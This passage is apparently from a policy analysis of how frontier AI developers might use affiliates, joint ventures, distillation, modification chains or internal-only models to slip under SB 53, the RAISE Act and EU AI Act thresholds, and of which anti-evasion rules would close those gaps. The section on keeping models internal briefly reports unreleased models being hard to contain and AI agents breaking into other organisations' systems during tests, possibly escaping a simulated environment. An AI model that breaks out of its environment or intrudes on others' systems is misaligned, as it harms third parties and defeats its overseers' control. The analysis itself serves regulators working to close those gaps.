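The sales company has trained nothing, so the duties fall on the training company either way. SB 53 doesn't specify how to treat payments within a group. If customers pay the sales company $400 million and it passes $300 million to the training company, their separate revenues add up to $700 million. Consolidated accounts would cancel the internal payment and show $400 million, which is below the threshold.

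Splitting the training between affiliates is a bigger problem, because the affiliate clause adds up their revenue but not their compute. California law defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If one company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and its sister company continues with another 6 × 10²⁵, the finished model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, but on a literal reading neither company crossed the threshold. A court might well reject that reading because it defeats the law's purpose.

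New York has mostly closed this gap. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final version of the RAISE Act, defines "person" to include a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert", so officials could treat the two sister companies as one developer.

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns a laboratory directly. The omission is probably a drafting error, since the state laws cover both direct and indirect control.

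Ball and Ramakrishnan considered the objection that a developer could avoid their spending test by splitting its research budget among several companies. They replied that courts can already deal with such arrangements. A court can "pierce the veil", ignoring a company's separate legal existence when its owners abuse it. A bankruptcy court can pool the assets and debts of related companies, and labour law can treat closely integrated companies as one employer. They also argued that so few companies work at the frontier that a sham would be obvious.

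Piercing the corporate veil is a convincing answer to a sham separation, but courts do it rarely and usually after somebody has been harmed. It also does nothing about companies that are really independent. MetLife's separation from Brighthouse is the closest financial precedent, because it produced two real companies with related risks. If two AI companies had different owners and worked together under a long contract, they would count in California as one small developer and one software reseller.

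### Joint ventures, minority stakes and hired teams

Neither state law defines "control". A shareholder with 60 percent of the votes plainly has it, but one with 30 percent may not. American bank law is more exact: an investor controls a bank if it holds at least 25 percent of any class of voting shares or chooses most of the directors, and the Federal Reserve can find that a smaller investor has a controlling influence. MetLife kept about 19 percent of Brighthouse when the two separated, and sold that stake the following year.

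Suppose two companies, each with revenue of $400 million, set up a 50-50 joint venture to train a frontier model. The venture has no revenue. If neither parent controls it alone, California may have to treat it as a small developer, no matter how much its parents spend. New York could again treat all three as a group acting in concert, with combined revenue of $800 million.

In the EU, coverage doesn't depend on the parent companies' revenue, but someone still has to be the provider. When a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually its coordinator, or sometimes the consortium itself, under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A company that has another firm develop a model and then sells it under its own name is also the provider, so it can't avoid the duties by contracting out the training.

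A company can also acquire a laboratory's abilities without buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including two of its three founders, and paid about $650 million, mostly to license its technology. Inflection stayed in business. In September, Britain's competition authority decided that the arrangement counted as a merger it could review, and cleared it.

AI safety laws have no comparable test. If the same thing happened to a laboratory that had trained a frontier model, it would keep its duties in California, even if everyone who understood the model had left. The company that hired the team would have no duties until it began a frontier training run of its own. This resembles GE Capital's sales, after which FSOC reviewed the seller closely and the buyers hardly at all. The gap matters less if the hiring company is already a large frontier developer,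 as many of the companies likely to hire such a team are.

### Building on another developer's model

Compute thresholds are hard to apply to modified models, because someone else has already done most of the computation. The European Commission's one-third rule addresses this by making a company the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

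Suppose the original model belongs to the systemic-risk class and took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a third of which is 2 × 10²⁵. A modifier that uses 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations does not become a provider, but one that uses 2.5 × 10²⁵ does. The new model is then also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties.

If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the European Commission replaces the limit with a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The company that used 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations would then be a provider after all, so its coverage depends partly on whether someone else published the original figure.

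The rule leaves a gap just below the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and an unrelated company modifies it using another 2 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, above the EU threshold, but the modification used less than a third of the original compute. Neither company has systemic-risk duties under the presumption. If the second company had used 4 × 10²⁴, it would have become a provider and had to count the first company's compute as well, for a total of 1.3 × 10²⁵.

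A chain of modifiers has a similar effect. Three unrelated companies could each add 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to the model that took 6 × 10²⁵, and together increase its training compute by three-quarters without any of them crossing the limit. The guidelines contain no method for adding up such changes.

Restructuring in this way does not avoid coverage if the companies are acting for one another. Any later development by the original provider, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, so a developer that paid a contractor to finish training would have to count the contractor's compute. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service, it matters who controls the weights, and the developer usually does.

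The one-third rule is also only an indicator of the underlying test, which is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines do not bind the courts. The Commission chose a limit that it expected few modifications to reach at first.

#### Distillation

Distillation is training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one to give it some of the larger model's ability with relatively little computation. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer of the smaller model counts the computation used to generate private training data, including data it throws away, but not the computation used to train the larger model.

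Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If a 500-billion-parameter model generated 2 trillion of those tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token, that adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total, 6.2 × 10²⁴, is below the EU threshold, even if training the larger model took 3 × 10²⁶. But if the developer generated 10 trillion tokens and kept only the best fifth, the generation alone would take 10²⁵ operations, and the small model would be over the threshold.

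Counting the discarded text is sensible, because the selection is part of what makes the small model good. Leaving out the larger model's training is harder to defend on safety grounds, since much of the small model's ability came from it, but there are practical reasons to do so. A small company that uses text from a popular chatbot may not know how much compute went into the chatbot, and counting all of it would put thousands of minor models into the class.

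When a developer distils its own model, however, the Commission could treat the small version as a later stage of the large one, with the same duties. The Commission defines "model" broadly and mentions distillation among the techniques that make one model hard to separate from the next.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if they cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The final text has no such provision. California's law doesn't mention distillation either, so a distilled model probably isn't covered in either state unless its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

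The closest financial precedent is the foreign bank that books business through its New York branch, where the 2014 rule did not count it.

### Training abroad

Moving a training run to another country does little to avoid coverage if the developer still wants to sell the model in the regulated market. The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever the provider is based, and a foreign provider must appoint a representative in the EU. New York's law covers models that are developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state.

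A foreign developer can stay out of the EU class by clearly excluding the European market in its terms. If a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the Commission regards that company as the provider. This ensures that some company is formally responsible for the model, but it could leave a software firm with 30 employees having to evaluate a frontier model it did not train and whose training records it has never seen. Such a firm would therefore have good reason to choose another model.

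The Federal Reserve took a similar approach to Barclays and Deutsche Bank in 2014, when it counted each group's US assets regardless of where the parent was based. Banks were easier to control, though, because their American subsidiaries had offices, staff and capital that a regulator could reach. A foreign AI developer may have none of these in the country, and attackers can use a model that isn't sold there.

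### Keeping the strongest model inside the company

A developer can avoid any duty that starts with a model's release by never releasing the model. Even a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars can now be worth its cost to the developer without being released, because it can write code and help build the next model. The problem used to look theoretical because a model that expensive had to earn money through sales.

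In August 2026 Anthropic described "Model 2", a model it used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. It had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company said it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release.

In November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. The models had been hard to contain or control even in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, offer narrower products to a limited group, or stop training more powerful models. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it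 safe.

Anthropic's point is correct for harm caused by running a model. A model that can break into computers can do so from inside the company that built it, and staff who rely on it every day may give it wide access. If developers restrict a model to internal use for safety reasons, a law that then relaxes oversight of the model would be badly designed.

#### California and New York

Both state laws apply once a developer has started training a frontier model, even if the developer never sells the model. A large frontier developer must cover internal use in its published safety framework. It must also send officials, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. These summaries are confidential. The developer has to publish its report on a particular model only when it makes the model available to outsiders, and giving the model to an outside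 tester doesn't count.

However, only developers with more than $500 million in revenue must produce the framework and the summaries, and a laboratory that was funded by investors and used its only model internally might never earn that much. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Keeping a model internal is therefore more likely to help a developer avoid the revenue threshold than the compute threshold.

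#### The EU research exemption

The duties in the EU AI Act mostly depend on a developer placing a model on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point, and a separate provision exempts research and testing before release.

The Commission reads "placing on the market" to include using a model in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. If a developer used an unreleased model to write most of the software behind a chatbot it sells in France, the Commission could argue that the model is essential to the chatbot. That argument would be much weaker if the developer used the model only to test research ideas.

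The AI Act's research exemption has become important because Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argued the exemption covered these tests. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, so that argument may soon be tested.

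The lawyers have a good case for a wholly new model that has never left the laboratory, but it is hard to extend further for two reasons. First, the testing exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, although it is unclear whether an accidental escape from a simulated environment counts as such a test. Second, if an earlier version of the model is already on sale, the Commission treats later development as part of the same model, and the provider must continuously assess and reduce the model's risks.

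The closest financial precedent is Barclays, which moved its card bank to avoid a capital requirement. A developer can similarly avoid some of the duties, which start when a model is placed on the market, by keeping the model off the market, even though it is just as capable.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would count internal use as deployment. It would cover a developer that had begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because the second test is based on spending instead of revenue, a developer that met both tests would be covered even if it had nothing to sell.

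### Open release and many small modifiers

The EU exempts some open models from documentation duties but not those with systemic risk, so a developer that publishes the weights of such a model is still covered. After publication, the developer has much less control over what happens to the model, because it cannot withdraw the copies.

Suppose 300 companies each use 10²³ operations to fine-tune an open model that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Together they use half as much compute as the original training, but none becomes a provider under the one-third rule because each uses only one six-hundredth of the original amount.

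Compute is a poor way to judge these changes. Training a model to ignore its safeguards can take very little computation, while harmlessly adapting it to another language may take a lot. The Commission could decide that a small modification had significantly changed a model's systemic risk, but it would have to depart from its own indicator and find the right company among hundreds.

GE Capital also spread its business among many buyers, several of whom were safer owners than it was. There is no similar reason to expect people who download a model to be more careful than its developer. Rules on specific uses, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, would probably work better than regulating everyone who modifies a model as a developer.

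### What recent reorganisations would change

Frontier developers have reorganised several times since 2025, for reasons including raising money and simplifying ownership. None of these reorganisations appears to have taken a developer out of a regulated class, but they are useful test cases for the laws' definitions of a developer and its affiliates.

OpenAI completed a recapitalisation in October 2025 that made its business a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Directors of a public benefit corporation must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. At the time, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held about 26 percent of the company, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation appoints the company's directors.

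Under the state laws, the developer is OpenAI Group or whichever of its subsidiaries trains the models. The foundation is an affiliate because it controls the board, while Microsoft probably is not, despite its slightly larger stake. OpenAI's own revenue is far above $500 million, so its classification doesn't depend on who counts as an affiliate. For a laboratory with $20 million in revenue, whether a large investor counts as an affiliate could decide its tier.

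SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. If the AI business remains a separate subsidiary, that subsidiary is the developer under California law, and SpaceX's revenue from rockets and satellites counts toward the subsidiary's total. If SpaceX absorbs the subsidiary, SpaceX is the developer. In the EU, the provider is whichever company puts the models on the market under its name. The merger did not change the revenue tier, since xAI already owned the social network X, which had well over $500 million in revenue.

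OpenAI and Anthropic have also been preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A listing would not affect coverage, because it changes a company's shareholders but not who trains its models. But it would reduce what a developer must disclose to New York about its owners.

### Comparing the anti-evasion tools

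| Tool | Where it exists | What it catches | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliate aggregation | California, New York, the FRONTIER Act bill | Revenue divided within a group | Independent partners |
| Successor rule | Section 117 of the Dodd-Frank Act | Mergers and changes of legal form | Sale of a model on its own, unless the rule includes it |
| Ban on dividing a service | The EU's Digital Markets Act | Splitting to get below a threshold | A division with a convincing business reason |
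| Ownership disclosure | New York | Changes of owner | Developers below the upper tier |
| Power to designate below the threshold | EU AI Act | A dangerous model under any corporate structure | Models that are unknown to the regulator or not on the market |
| Duties that start at training | California and New York | Models that nobody sells | Training runs below the compute threshold |

Affiliate aggregation is the cheapest of these, because large groups already prepare combined accounts. Its limits are those of the word "control".

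#### Successors

A successor rule keeps duties attached to a business when its owner changes. FSOC read section 117 as such a rule in the Zions case. California's and New York's AI laws have no such clause. Ordinary merger law would usually pass a developer's obligations to the company that absorbed it. But a company that bought only the weights would not have "trained" the model, and could sell access to it without becoming a frontier developer.

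California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, was stronger than either. It would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities if affiliated companies had arranged their structure to avoid liability unreasonably. This would have helped a court decide who should pay after a harm, but it would not have specified in advance, for a regulator, which company had to test the model.

#### A ban on dividing a service

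Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services in order to get below the thresholds. The Commission can still designate a company that does so. The AI Act has no equivalent rule.

Because of the words "in order to", the Commission might have to argue about motive. The same problem has made FSOC's unused anti-evasion power under section 113(c) look difficult to apply. An anti-evasion rule for AI could avoid it by treating companies as one developer whenever they share weights, computing capacity or research staff to train the same model, whatever their reason for doing so.

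#### Disclosure

A large frontier developer in New York must file a statement that names its owners. A private company must list everyone who holds a stake of at least 5 percent or held one in the past five years, including in a predecessor. A publicly traded company must list only owners with at least 50 percent. The developer must file again whenever the ownership of a frontier model changes.

Given the ownership stakes in OpenAI in October 2025, its statement would name both the foundation and Microsoft if it were private but neither if it were listed, even though the foundation chooses the board. Federal securities law requires most large shareholders of listed companies to disclose their stakes, so the information would still exist, but New York's office would have to look for it.

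Disclosure can show officials that a developer has reorganised, but it does not keep the developer covered. The penalty for failing to file is also small, at $1,000 a day plus any fees owed. Only large frontier developers have to file, so a company that had already dropped below $500 million would not have to tell the office about its latest restructuring.

#### Designation below the threshold and duties at training

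The power to designate individual models makes corporate structure much less important. The Commission could designate the model that took 9 × 10²⁴ operations at one company and 2 × 10²⁴ at another, provided that somebody had put it on the market. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 included a more limited version of this flexibility. It let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, according to the California State Assembly. Legislators removed that power, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and left the state's technology department to recommend changes.

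If the duties start on the first day of a large training run, a developer also cannot escape them by selling the project halfway through or never releasing the model. The EU gets part of this benefit by requiring providers to estimate their compute before training begins and notify the Commission if they expect to cross the threshold.

Duties that begin at training cover models kept for internal use, which EU rules may miss. A power to designate models below the compute threshold covers those that California's rules miss because they were trained with less compute.

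### The objection to counting too many companies together

The more broadly a law combines the revenues of related companies, the more it includes companies that have little to do with a model. If an investment fund owned 60 percent of each of two competing laboratories that share nothing, California would add their revenues together because they are under common control. If AI law borrowed the 25 percent test from banking, a cloud company that took a 30 percent stake in a laboratory in return for computing capacity could have its entire revenue counted toward the laboratory's total.

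*More on SB 53*, a critique of the California bill, objected that the $500 million threshold counts all of a company's revenue instead of only its revenue from AI. Aggregation makes this problem worse, because a small laboratory could move into the upper tier due to its investor's revenue from an unrelated business, such as bookselling. Some laboratories might turn down useful investment to avoid this.

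There are good replies to this objection. Aggregation applies only after someone has trained a model above the compute threshold, so it cannot bring an ordinary start-up under the law. The investor's revenue affects how the law classifies the laboratory, but the laboratory's duties do not pass to the investor. A laboratory that can afford 10²⁶ operations can usually afford to write a safety framework.

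The case of the competing laboratories is harder, and a rebuttable presumption would suit it. The law could treat commonly owned developers as one unless they showed that they shared no weights, staff, research or computing capacity. The developers would hold the evidence, as Zions did.

New York's "acting in concert" clause worries cloud providers and universities for a different reason. It could make them count as part of the developer, and the law doesn't define the phrase. Renting out chips under an ordinary contract should not count as acting in concert, but jointly designing and training a model probably would. New York also exempts its accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research, along with Empire AI, a publicly supported research consortium. The exemption does not cover companies that work with them, so a developer could not avoid the law by running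 its training through a university lab.
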